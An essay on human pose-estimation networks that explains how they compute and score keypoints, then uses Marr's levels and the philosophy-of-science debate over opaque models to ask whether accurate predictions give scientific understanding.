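# Do Accurate Pose-Estimation Networks Explain Anything? Black-Box Vision Models, Scientific Understanding and Interpretability

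## What a pose network computes and what remains hidden

Human pose estimation means locating the parts of a person's body in a photograph. Researchers fix the list of parts in advance and call each one a keypoint. The most widely used list, from a public collection of everyday photographs called COCO, has seventeen keypoints: the nose, plus the left and right eye, ear, shoulder, elbow, wrist, hip, knee and ankle. Animators use the results to drive characters, fitness apps to correct squats, and gait researchers to study how people walk. The best pose-estimation programs are neural networks. Their designers supply labelled examples and a training procedure, which produces the program without anyone writing rules for finding a wrist.

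In two dimensions, a pose network outputs a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each keypoint, or thirty-four numbers for one COCO skeleton. In three dimensions it must also estimate each keypoint's depth, which is a harder kind of problem because a photograph does not record depth. A forearm that looks short may point towards the camera or away from it. Most methods that work from a single camera first find the keypoints in the image and then "lift" them into space. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Monocular and Multi-view 3D Human Pose Estimation Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Martinez and colleagues in which a simple lifting network made much smaller errors with the true image keypoints than with detected ones, so a large part of the three-dimensional error comes from detecting keypoints in the image. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) recovers the whole surface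 of the body, including the hands and feet, from one image.

Camera pose has a similar name but is a different quantity, the position and orientation of the camera that took the picture. Textbooks have for decades covered the geometry that links it to the image, so it will be a useful comparison later.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the photograph shows a woman throwing a ball, with two friends behind her. A "bottom-up" system finds every joint in the picture and then groups the joints by person. A "top-down" system runs a separate detector that draws a box around each person, then handles one box at a time. Top-down systems are generally more accurate, and this example follows one. The program crops the picture to the thrower and resizes the crop, often to 256 by 192 pixels.

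The crop enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular image, and its weights are the numbers that define its arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every image. In a convolutional layer, the weights form small filters, perhaps three cells by three. The layer slides each filter across the grid and records how strongly each patch matches it. With each further layer, a single activation depends on a larger area of the photograph.

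A transformer has another way of combining distant parts of an image. Yang, Quan and colleagues (2020), in *TransPose*, built a small pose network that shows it clearly. In one version, convolutional layers shrink the crop to a grid of 32 by 24, which makes 768 locations with 256 activations each. Four attention layers follow. In each of them, every location computes three lists of numbers from its activations: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of location *i* with the keys of all 768 locations, converts the results into shares that sum to one, and adds to location *i* the values of all locations in those shares. In symbols, the table of shares is

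$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d$ is their length, and the entry $A_{ij}$ is the share that location *i* takes from location *j*. Activations near an ankle can therefore draw on activations near a hip in a single step. A layer usually runs several such comparisons side by side, each with its own weights, and each of these is an attention head. This version of TransPose has eight heads per layer.

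A small output stage then enlarges the grid to 64 by 48 and computes seventeen scores at every cell, one per keypoint, producing seventeen heatmaps. If the network has located the left wrist correctly, the left-wrist heatmap has high scores around the thrower's left wrist and scores near zero everywhere else.

### From heatmap to coordinates

The simplest way to get a coordinate out of a heatmap is to take the cell with the highest score, an operation with the name argmax:

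$$\hat{J} = \arg\max_{p}\, \hat{h}_p .$$

Here $\hat{h}_p$ is the predicted score at cell $p$ and $\hat{J}$ the estimated location. If the scores are proportional to a likelihood, as *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) notes, argmax picks the most likely location. To train such a network, engineers need a heatmap to aim at, and they make one by placing a smooth Gaussian bump at the spot $(x, y)$ that a human annotator marked:

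$$h(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{(u-x)^2+(v-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training reduces the loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted and target heatmaps, averaged over all cells. The bump in the target is an engineering device to help the network learn. A 64 by 48 heatmap has 3,072 cells and only one of them is the right answer, so with a single-cell target, a network that output zeros everywhere would already have a very low loss. *RSPose* (Keles, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of target on ViTPose, a transformer for pose estimation. Accuracy on the COCO scale described below was 67.7 with single-cell targets and 75.8 with Gaussian bumps. A broad heatmap is not necessarily a sign of uncertainty about a joint, because the network was trained to reproduce broad targets.

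Argmax has two drawbacks. It returns a whole cell, and at this resolution a cell spans four pixels of the crop. It also has no useful derivative, so training cannot push on the coordinate itself. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Integral Human Pose Regression*, take an expectation over the heatmap instead. This is the soft-argmax:

$$\hat{J} = \sum_{p} \frac{e^{\beta \hat{h}_p}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\beta \hat{h}_{p'}}}\; p .$$

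The fraction turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. The sum is a weighted average of grid positions, so it can fall between cells. The loss is now the squared distance between the estimated and the true coordinate, $\lVert \hat{J} - J \rVert^2$. As *Human Pose Regression by Combining Indirect Part Detection and Contextual Information* (2017) points out, the designer no longer needs an artificial target. The network can form any heatmap whose weighted average is close to the true coordinate.

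The argmax and the expectation of a heatmap can give very different locations. Suppose the normalised heatmap for the left wrist puts 60 per cent of its weight at column 10, where the left wrist is, and 40 per cent at column 30, where the right wrist is. The argmax is column 10, but the expectation is column 18, where there is no wrist.

A third option skips the heatmap. In direct coordinate regression the last layer simply outputs the coordinates, $2k$ numbers for $k$ joints. Toshev and Szegedy (2013), in *DeepPose*, trained such a network by minimising the summed squared distances

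$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert y_i - \psi_i(x;\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the image, $y_i$ the true position of joint *i*, and $\psi_i(x;\theta)$ the network's estimate with weights $\theta$. Fast systems still work this way. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) keeps the direct output but replaces the plain regression loss with a probabilistic one, which also gives better-calibrated estimates.

### Training and scoring

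Training repeats one cycle many times. The program runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network, computes the loss, uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. COCO supplies over 200,000 images and about 250,000 labelled people, according to *ER-Pose* (2026). The heatmap and coordinate losses above have no terms for bones, limb lengths or the number of arms a person has.

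The largest current systems add a training stage before this one. *Sapiens2* (Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of networks from Meta that first train on a billion photographs of people without keypoint labels. The networks learn to fill in masked patches of an image and to produce matching summaries for different views of the same image. The engineers then train them on pose, with heatmaps for 308 keypoints, 243 of them on the face. They put no explicit knowledge of the human body into the first stage beyond the choice of photographs.

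The plainest measure of accuracy is mean end-point error, the average distance between predicted and true keypoints. In three dimensions it usually goes by the name MPJPE, mean per joint position error. *DSR-Net* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{MPJPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert_2 ,$$

with $\hat{p}_i$ and $p_i$ the predicted and true positions of joint *i*. A second version first aligns the whole predicted skeleton with the true one, so that an error in where the person stands does not count as an error in how they stand.

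COCO uses a more elaborate score. For each person it computes the object keypoint similarity,

$$\mathrm{OKS} = \frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-d_i^2 / 2s^2k_i^2\right)\,\delta(v_i>0)}{\sum_i \delta(v_i>0)},$$

where $d_i$ is the error at keypoint *i*, $s$ is the size of the person in the image, and the $\delta$ terms restrict the average to keypoints that annotators labelled. The tolerance $k_i$ has a nice origin. Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, explain that it comes from 5,000 images that several people annotated, and reflects how consistently they clicked on that keypoint. People agree more closely about an eye than about a hip, so an error of the same length costs more at the eye. A prediction counts as correct if its similarity exceeds a threshold. Average precision, or AP, summarises how many predictions are correct and how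 many people the system finds when it ranks its predictions by confidence, and the COCO figure averages this over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

The best entry in the 2016 COCO challenge scored 60.8 out of 100. Keles and colleagues reached 79.9 in November 2025 with crops of 256 by 192 pixels. *SDPose* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.2 for the larger of two first-generation Sapiens models, which takes crops of 1024 by 768. Its successor of April 2026 scores 82.3, but that score can't be compared with the 82.2 because it comes from Meta's own test of 11,000 images with 308 keypoints. The best older Sapiens model scores 78.3 on that test.

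These high scores leave out a good deal. Ronchi and Perona sorted the localisation errors of the two best 2016 systems into four kinds: small jitter around the right spot, outright misses, inversions (left for right) and swaps (another person's joint). Misses lowered AP by about 15 per cent and inversions by about 4, but a single AP figure combines all four kinds. Fan (2026), in *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP*, adds that AP also pools visible keypoints with occluded ones and does not measure joint angles, which are what a physiotherapist wants. When Liang and colleagues restyled the COCO photographs as Monet paintings and kept the original labels, the AP of the Sapiens model fell from 82.2 to 59.6. The restyling may well have blurred some joints too much to locate, but the poses were unchanged, and the model's score on ordinary photographs did not predict the drop.

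### From written models to learned ones

Before neural networks, researchers modelled the body by hand, with separate detectors for the parts and explicit rules for how one part could lie relative to the next. These models were less accurate, but anyone could read their assumptions about the body. Toshev and Szegedy, at Google, replaced them with a general-purpose network of seven layers and about 40 million weights, followed by further networks that refined each joint from a closer crop. They considered it an advantage that nobody had to design the features, the part detectors or the interactions between joints. Heatmap networks such as Stacked Hourglass and HRNet came next, then transformers such as ViTPose, while real-time systems went back to direct regression. *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same progression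 across all computer vision that deals with people, from hand-crafted features, which were interpretable but limited by their built-in assumptions, to learned features and then large pretrained models.

### What is open to inspection and what is not

A pose network can be a black box even when nothing about it is concealed. The largest Sapiens2 model has about five billion weights in 56 layers, with 32 attention heads in each. The people who trained it have every weight, the exact layout, the loss and the training images, and they can compute any activation for any photograph.

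They lack a description of all this at a useful level, between the individual weights and the final score. Such a description would identify the features, which are the properties of the image that the activations respond to. An activation that helps to place an elbow might respond to a crease in a sleeve, the outline of a bent arm, or something nobody has a word for. The description would also explain how the network relates the parts of the body. When the thrower's left wrist is behind her back, a good network still places it somewhere sensible. It could get the same coordinate from the elbow and the usual length of a forearm, from the other arm and the way people usually throw, or only from where left wrists tend to be in COCO photographs.

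Researchers have acknowledged this from the start. Toshev and Szegedy wrote that interactions between joints are "implicitly captured" by the hidden layers, since all the joints share the same internal features. This places the information somewhere among 40 million parameters without identifying it. Seven years later, in the TransPose paper, Yang and colleagues still found it unclear how pose networks capture the spatial relations between body parts. They argued that convolutional networks are deep and spread these relations over many weights and activations. They also noted that the filters are the same for every image, whereas an explanation of one estimate has to be about that image, and that most of the available tools were made for networks that name the object in a picture, which is a different task from locating a joint. TransPose's attention layers help to a degree, because anyone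 can print the table of shares for a given photograph. But a share shows only how much one location took from another, not what the values carried. In *Analyzing and Diagnosing Pose Estimation with Attributions*, He, Yang and colleagues similarly find the field's steady gains "hard to interpret beyond sheer accuracy".

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing description in terms that a person can state and check against the network. Some methods trace an estimate back to the pixels that contributed to it. Others search the activations for recognisable features, or change an activation and record how the output changes.

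Whether pose estimation needs any of this depends on what people want from it. An accuracy score may be enough for an animator who just needs a skeleton. Someone who wants to know how a body's pose can be recovered from a flat picture already has a working solution and can inspect every number in it. Does having that solution amount to understanding the problem, even in part? If not, what would a description of the network's insides have to contain to provide that understanding?

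## Deciding what is to be explained

Suppose a network recovers the ball thrower's pose in three dimensions, correct to the centimetre at every joint. Whether this explains anything depends on what someone wants explained, which could be at least four things: the network's own behaviour, the problem of getting a pose from a picture, the human body, or how people and animals see bodies.

### Four targets

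Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that people make two different requests about the network. Some want to know about a single estimate, such as why the network put the left wrist at this spot in this photograph. A good answer names what in the photograph made a difference to the result. Others want to know about the whole model, meaning the general function from pictures to poses that training produced. A good answer then lets someone predict which photographs the network will get wrong before running it on them. The network's accuracy on a photograph of someone throwing a ball doesn't settle whether it would still have found the thrower's wrist if the ball had been painted out.

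The vision problem exists whether or not anyone builds a network. People and machines regularly work out a pose from a flat photograph, so something must make up for the missing depth. A good answer would list the facts about bodies, light and cameras that do this, and show that, together with the picture, they leave only one possible pose, or a few. It would hold for any person or machine. Accurate output doesn't show, for example, which facts are enough to tell a forearm pointing towards the camera from one pointing away.

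A gait researcher usually cares about the body itself, and may ask why a walker's left arm swings forward with the right leg. A good answer would come from anatomy and mechanics: masses, muscles, forces, and the effort that different ways of walking require. A pose network can measure the arm swing of ten thousand walkers, and without such measurements there may be nothing precise to explain. But ten thousand correct skeletons only record that the arm swings. Similarly, the philosopher Beisbart notes in *Digging deeper with deep learning* that fitting a Gaussian curve to the distribution of human heights does not explain it.

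How people see bodies is a question about the viewer. Researchers study it by recording brain activity and by asking people what they see. In studies of the second kind, psychologists show a "point-light walker", a moving figure made only of dots at the main joints. Without perspective, the dots fit a person facing the viewer and a person facing away equally well. Yet people see the walker as facing them in about 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and the causes remain unclear, according to *Further Explorations of the Facing Bias in Biological Motion Perception*.

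*Inverting the Facing-the-Viewer Bias for Biological Motion Stimuli* traces a social explanation back to the first report of the bias: an approaching person may be a threat or may want to talk. *Both Physical Exercise and Progressive Muscle Relaxation Reduce the Facing-the-Viewer Bias* adds that mistaking an approaching person for a retreating one could be more harmful than the opposite mistake. This would fit the finding that people see male walkers as facing them more often than female ones. A good explanation would identify the process in the viewer that produces the bias and predict when the bias grows or shrinks. A network might also choose "facing" three times out of four for an unrelated reason, such as that most people in its training photographs look at the camera, so matching the percentage would not explain why people have the bias.

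### Marr's three levels

It is easy to confuse the vision problem with the network's behaviour, because the network solves the problem. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, warned against this kind of confusion in *Vision* (1982). He complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had long treated a program that carried out a task as a theory of the task. They could then often find out whether the program could handle a particular case only by running it. The engineers of pose networks are in much the same position. Nobody could have predicted from the Sapiens model's weights how far its accuracy would fall on Monet-style pictures.

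Marr proposed three levels at which to understand any device that processes information, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing. Marr noted that these conditions define addition mathematically, so no other operation would meet them.

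The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a representation and an algorithm. A cash register can represent numbers as Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. With Roman numerals, it would need a clumsier procedure for the same sums. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors may follow the same procedure, and Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

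Marr thought that the top level mattered most and that his colleagues neglected it. He compared explaining perception from neurons alone to explaining how birds fly from nothing but their feathers, whose shape makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. He also used the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box that seems to flip as one looks at it. Part of the explanation must be a brain circuit with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that left out the main fact, that two different solid boxes fit the same flat drawing.

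On this scheme, a trained pose network is only partly explained. Its hardware is ordinary computer chips. Every multiplication in its procedure can be inspected, but the middle level also requires a statement of what the numbers represent, and nobody has one for most activations. At the top level, the training loss specifies what the network should compute, a peak where the annotator clicked, but not why. An earlier essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977), remarks that "Take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the problem of reaching it. A heatmap loss likewise defines success without identifying which properties of pictures and bodies make it possible.

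There may be no top-level theory to find. In the same essay Marr separated Type 1 theories, which state cleanly what is to be computed and why, from Type 2 theories, which cover problems solved by many processes at once, where the interaction of those processes is "its own simplest description". His candidate for a Type 2 theory was protein folding, where many influences act on the molecule and each can be decisive at some moment. Recovering a pose could be similar, with clothing, lighting, habit and anatomy each mattering in some photographs. But as Marr saw, failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that there isn't one. In a large program, the few important decisions can be hidden among many minor ones. A network with billions of weights has far more minor details to search through, and no programmer made its decisions.

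### One forearm, two positions

Part of the pose problem does have a clean theory, and it fits on half a page. Assume that the camera is far enough from the thrower that differences in depth across her body hardly affect how large each part looks. A point at position $(X, Y, Z)$, with $Z$ the depth, then appears in the image at

$$u = sX, \qquad v = sY,$$

where $s$ is the scale in pixels per centimetre. This is scaled orthographic projection. The depth $Z$ does not occur in either equation, so the projection discards it completely.

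The lengths of the bones bring some of it back, as Taylor, in *Reconstruction of Articulated Objects from Point Correspondences in a Single Uncalibrated Image*, showed before neural networks took over the field. Let the forearm have true length $L$, and let $l$ be the length it appears to have in the image after division by $s$. The apparent length covers the sideways and vertical differences between elbow and wrist, and Pythagoras supplies the rest:

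$$L^2 = l^2 + \Delta Z^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta Z = \pm\sqrt{L^2 - l^2}.$$

If the thrower's forearm is 26 cm long and appears to be 10 cm long, then $\Delta Z = \pm\sqrt{676-100} = \pm 24$ cm. Her wrist is either 24 cm nearer to the camera than her elbow or 24 cm further away, and the equation doesn't determine which.

It also assumes that the scale is known, which in an ordinary photograph it isn't. If the forearm spans 50 pixels, it appears 10 cm long at 5 pixels per centimetre, as above. At 2.5 pixels per centimetre it appears 20 cm long, and the depth difference shrinks to about 17 cm. At roughly 1.9 it appears its full 26 cm and must lie parallel to the image. The scale can't be smaller than that, because the forearm would then appear longer than it is. Taylor's program used the smallest scale that every bone allowed. That choice already relies on a fact about typical photographs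 rather than about geometry, namely that most show at least one limb almost side-on.

The two-way choice of which end is nearer arises for every segment of the body. *Estimating Articulated Human Motion With Covariance Scaled Sampling* (Sminchisescu and Triggs, 2003) counts at least ten main segments, which gives at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ poses with exactly the same joints in the image. Taylor's stick figure has eleven segments and therefore 2,048 poses. His program did not choose among them. A person looked at the photograph and entered which end of each segment was nearer. With those answers, and the scale taken from an actor's height, the reconstructed hands, elbows and shoulders came within 3.8 cm on average of the positions that a tracking system recorded, once Taylor had aligned the two sets of points. A few lines of code and a handful of yes-or-no answers were enough to achieve this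 accuracy, but the program contained no account of how the person could see which way the arms were pointing.

The choice remains under perspective projection. In *Kinematic Jump Processes For Monocular 3D Human Tracking*, also from 2003, Sminchisescu and Triggs describe the general case. If the elbow's position is known, the wrist must lie on a sphere around it whose radius is the forearm's length. The wrist must also lie on the straight line from the camera through its image. That line generally crosses the sphere twice, so the wrist has two possible positions.

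### What removes the ambiguity

Joint limits rule out some poses, since a knee does not bend forwards, but fewer than one might expect. The elbow is a hinge, but the upper arm can also rotate about its own axis at the shoulder, so together the two joints allow the wrist to reach both positions. Sminchisescu and Triggs found that even with strong joint limits, the number of candidate poses typically still grows exponentially with the number of segments.

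Knowledge of common postures helps much more. Chen and Ramanan (2016), in *3D Human Pose Estimation = 2D Pose Estimation + Matching*, tested how much with a simple method. They found the joints in the image, searched a library of roughly 200,000 recorded poses for the one whose projection matched best, and copied its depths. On Human3.6M, a collection of studio recordings of everyday activities, the average error was 83 mm, compared with 88 and 108 mm for two earlier systems on the same test. Given the true joint positions in the image, the error fell to 57.5 mm. The method assumes that the photograph adds nothing once the joints are known. Chen and Ramanan said that this is not quite true, and showed a case where the best match in the library was the wrong pose. With their estimated joint positions and the true depths, the error would have been about half as large, so common postures had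 left a good deal about depth undetermined.

A program that checks only whether a pose fits the image keypoints can accept a badly wrong pose. *Flexible Geometric Guidance for Probabilistic Human Pose Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidate poses per picture and steers them towards the detected joints. In some of its failures, the upper body folds backwards at the hips instead of forwards, which looks right from the camera's position but impossible from any other.

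The rest of the picture holds further clues. If the thrower's forearm hides part of her chest, it must be in front of the chest. *Learning Visibility for Robust Dense Human Body Estimation* (2022) uses this in training by penalising any estimate that places the hidden part nearer to the camera than the part covering it. Shading is also a clue, and Marr describes how Berthold Horn derived an equation linking the brightness of each image point to the slope of the surface there, which gives the shape if the lighting and the reflectance of the surface are known. They usually aren't known in a holiday snapshot, though a sleeve that darkens towards the cuff may still help. *A Single 2D Pose with Context is Worth Hundreds* (2023) uses such clues without identifying them explicitly. It passes on the keypoint detector's internal activations as well as its coordinates, because image context can reduce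 ambiguities that the coordinates leave.

Estimating absolute size requires another kind of fact, because a small person close by and a large person further away can produce the same image. *MetricPose* (2026) notes that current systems commonly rely on typical body proportions, poses and camera settings learned from large photograph collections, and that the results are reliable only to the extent that the new picture resembles those photographs.

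An accurate network must be using some of these facts, because many poses fit the same projection, but the coordinates it outputs don't show which ones. *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) observes that networks given only keypoints can be accurate, so shading isn't necessary on the usual tests. A network given the whole photograph might still depend on shading, and testing this requires removing the shading. *Cue3D* (2025) ran this kind of test on programs that build a three-dimensional model of an object from one picture. On intact pictures, one program had an error score of about 53 and another about 75. Disturbing the edges in the pictures raised the first program's error to about 79 and the second's to only 76. The more accurate program therefore depended far more on edges, which could not be seen from its score on intact pictures.

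### Understanding why, and merely possible explanations

Explanatory understanding means grasping why something is so. Beisbart, drawing on several philosophical accounts, sets five conditions for it. There must be an explanation, which he treats as an argument leading to the fact through a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern that unifies many cases. The explanation must be correct, at least in the main respects. The person must accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to draw inferences from it.

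Beisbart turns to the philosopher Alison Hills for the inferences. She lists abilities that anyone with such understanding should have, including putting the explanation in one's own words and working out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. Somebody who knows the foreshortening equation can do this. If the forearm had appeared 25.5 cm long, the depth difference would have been about 5 cm, and if it had appeared the full 26 cm, the difference would have been zero. A half-centimetre error in apparent length therefore becomes an error of about five centimetres in depth when a limb is nearly side-on. At an apparent length of 10 cm, the same error changes the depth by only about 2 mm. Somebody who knows the equation can thus predict, without running a program, where depth estimates from foreshortening will be least precise. Somebody who has only the network can alter the photograph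 and run it again, but this gives the new answer without a reason for it. Philosophers disagree about how valuable that is.

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the case at hand. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, given what is known, while a how-actually explanation describes how it does come about. Suppose a network correctly places the thrower's wrist in front of her elbow. It might have used the fact that her forearm covers part of her chest, or it might have used the usual posture of people who throw balls. Both accounts are coherent and lead to the right coordinate, but at most one is the complete explanation for this network, and the coordinate isn't evidence for one over the other.

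Marr faced the same difficulty in his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms based on the same computational theory of stereo vision, the recovery of depth from differences between the two eyes' images. Experiments on human observers showed that the brain does not use the first algorithm, and gave the best evidence that it uses something roughly like the second. Marr argued more generally that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach their limits or lose information they need. For the thrower, this suggests testing networks on photographs of rare postures in which one limb plainly covers another. A network that depends on common postures should get the depth wrong in these photographs, while one that depends on occlusion should get it right.

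Beisbart considers the argument that accuracy is evidence of a true explanation, because a network could hardly predict so well with false explanatory information inside it. He replies that the network may contain only a how-possibly explanation, and that present networks cover so narrow a range of cases that correlations might be enough. Accuracy does establish a fact about the vision problem, which is that pictures of the kind tested, together with regularities in the training data, contain enough information to recover the pose. It doesn't identify those regularities. The foreshortening equation is a how-actually explanation of why one set of image joints fits so many poses, but it is only a how-possibly explanation of how a particular network estimates depth until someone finds the relevant quantities inside the network and shows that the output depends on them.

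| Target | A question that accurate output leaves open | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The network's behaviour | Would it still find the wrist without the ball in the picture? | Changes to the image or to internal activations, with a record of how the estimate moves |
| The vision problem | Which facts tell a forearm pointing forwards from one pointing back? | A derivation showing which poses each fact rules out, and tests on pictures where the fact is missing |
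| The body and its movement | Why does the left arm swing with the right leg? | Measurements of forces and effort, and experiments that alter how people walk |
| How people and animals see bodies | Why do people see an ambiguous walker as facing them? | Experiments on viewers, including cases where rival explanations predict different errors |

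## The dispute over whether an opaque model can give understanding

### Prediction as a scientific result

Pose networks find joints more accurately than any hand-built model of the body. Some scientists would count this as progress in the science of vision even though nobody can say how the networks do it, while others would call it good engineering. Linguists and computer scientists had much the same argument about statistical models of language, which researchers train on large amounts of text, after a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011. The linguist Noam Chomsky complained that the field had adopted a new notion of scientific success, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

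Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that accurate prediction is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also showed that a memorable rule can be inaccurate. In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" gives the right order about 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to about 75 per cent, because words like "science" and "ancient" are almost three times as common as words like "receive".

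Another of Norvig's examples helps his case less. If $n$ Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, there are $n(n-1)/2$ handshakes. A table with the answer for each $n$ from 0 to 9 gives the same numbers, and Norvig treats the formula and the table as one theory, since the court has at most nine members. But he grants that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice. A pose network does more than a table, because it can handle photographs outside its training set. But when conditions change, its users still have no formula from which to work out what to expect.

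Chomsky also objected to the method, saying in a 2010 lecture that nobody would study bee communication by filming swarms and running statistics on the tapes. Liberman (2011), in *Straw men and Bee Science*, agreed that explanation is the main motive of science, but answered with the history of bee research. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began it after a laboratory scientist declared them colour-blind, a claim that fieldwork among flowers made very hard to believe. His student Martin Lindauer recorded in detail how one bee spent the 25 days of its life. They kept such records to find out how bees navigate and divide their work, and were held back by having too few. Pose networks could similarly help gait research by supplying more measurements, provided that researchers have a question to answer with them.

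The statistician Leo Breiman had described the two camps in 2001. He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assumed a fairly simple process had produced their data, and used the data to work out its details. The rest, along with many computer scientists, used algorithms to find the function that predicted best, and did not expect its form to match anything in nature. Breiman wanted more use of the second approach, partly because, in Norvig's summary, many different models usually fit a complex problem about equally well, so a good fit can't show which of them is true. This is a fair reason to distrust simple models, but it applies to complicated ones too. For example, two pose networks with equal scores may use different clues to estimate depth.

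Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, accepts that statisticians were often too timid, but not that prediction comes first and explanation second. Researchers usually test a predictive model on data they held back from training. Kass objects that this treats the held-back data as statistically equivalent to the new data that matter, an assumption he calls "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings". Findings last when they hold up across different experiments, instruments and sometimes species. A test on held-back data misses problems like the Sapiens pose model's loss of accuracy on Monet-style pictures. The model's score on ordinary photographs is valid for those photographs, but it does not show how well the model handles other kinds of image.

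In *Deep Learning*, Kaleem Siddiqi of McGill University criticizes colleagues in computer vision who take a ready-made network, adjust it a little, press a button and publish the benchmark score, with "hacks that few care to analyze or really understand". The short note gives no evidence of how common this practice is. His criticism applies to researchers who stop at the score, and not all do. Ronchi and Perona, for example, sorted the errors of two leading pose systems by type.

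### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Suppose researchers want to go beyond scoring a network and use it to understand something. The network correctly places the ball thrower's wrist 24 cm in front of her elbow, but they can't follow its workings. Philosophers have argued about whether that matters, using examples from medicine, weather forecasting and physics rather than pose estimation, so one has to infer what each would say about the thrower.

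Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not the main problem. Her case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that everyone understands can still fail to explain anything about the world.
2. A model can explain something even if its users don't know how it carries out its steps.
3. Researchers know more about a deep network than its inputs and outputs.
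4. Equally opaque networks give different amounts of understanding, depending on how much outside evidence connects them with their subject.
5. So what mainly limits understanding is a lack of such evidence, and not opacity.

Sullivan's example of a model that everyone understands is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling laid out two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the coins separate into blocks, although the rule requires only 30 per cent of like neighbours. Anyone can follow every step, but for years the model showed only how mild preferences could segregate a city. Studies in the early 1990s then gave limited evidence that such preferences are one of the actual causes. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting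 a model to its subject.

Sullivan's case for tolerating hidden steps is modest and hard to dispute. A climate program may need to compute factorials, such as $5! = 5\times4\times3\times2\times1$, and there are at least two ways to program them. A climate scientist can explain a weather pattern without knowing which one the programmer chose. Sullivan concedes that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs, but she denies that deep networks are like this. Engineers know how they trained the networks, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected an output, can reveal that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

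She then compares three networks she considers equally opaque. The first distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help a doctor explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training pictures showed.

The second, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 diseases from the medical records of more than 700,000 patients. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that having had the test is only weak evidence that a patient has the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the causes of disease.

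The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time, and a gay woman from a straight woman 83 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces orientation to hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. The network is accurate, but its link to the hormonal theory is almost entirely missing.

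These cases make it very plausible that the link matters. They are weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing networks with equally good links but different degrees of opacity.

Whether the thrower's network gives understanding depends largely on the question. If the question is how a photograph can reveal depth, the network resembles the melanoma classifier. Geometry and optics already establish that foreshortening, occlusion and shading carry information about depth, so Sullivan would probably say that the network gives some understanding of the vision problem. She would presumably change her mind if tests showed that it relied on a proxy, such as the furniture in the studio where the training pictures were taken. If the question is why a walker's arms swing, there is almost no link, because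 nobody has connected anything in the network with muscles or forces.

In *Deep Learning in Science*, Justin (2024) reviews the replies to Sullivan. The best known is by Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who accept that networks can predict well, suggest how something could come about, and point researchers towards hypotheses. They consider all of this necessary for understanding, but too far from an explanation to provide much understanding. They can accept Sullivan's thesis if "understanding" means no more than this, but they would then consider it a weak thesis.

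They also doubt that her networks provide possible explanations. Schelling's model describes something that might cause segregation, but Deep Patient shows only that one can predict schizophrenia from medical records, not what might cause it. This objection has less force against a pose network. Vision scientists want to know how to get a pose from a picture, so it is relevant to them that a solution exists. But the network shows only that there is one, without describing it.

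The comparison with factorials has a weakness too. A climate scientist who ignores how a program computes factorials still knows what a factorial is, and so knows what the program must return for every whole number. The thrower's crop consists of 147,456 numbers, and nobody has a definition that gives the correct depth of a wrist for every possible set of them. People have only a finite collection of photographs labeled with the correct answers, so they lack an independent description of the function as well as an account of how the network computes it.

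### A single estimate and many

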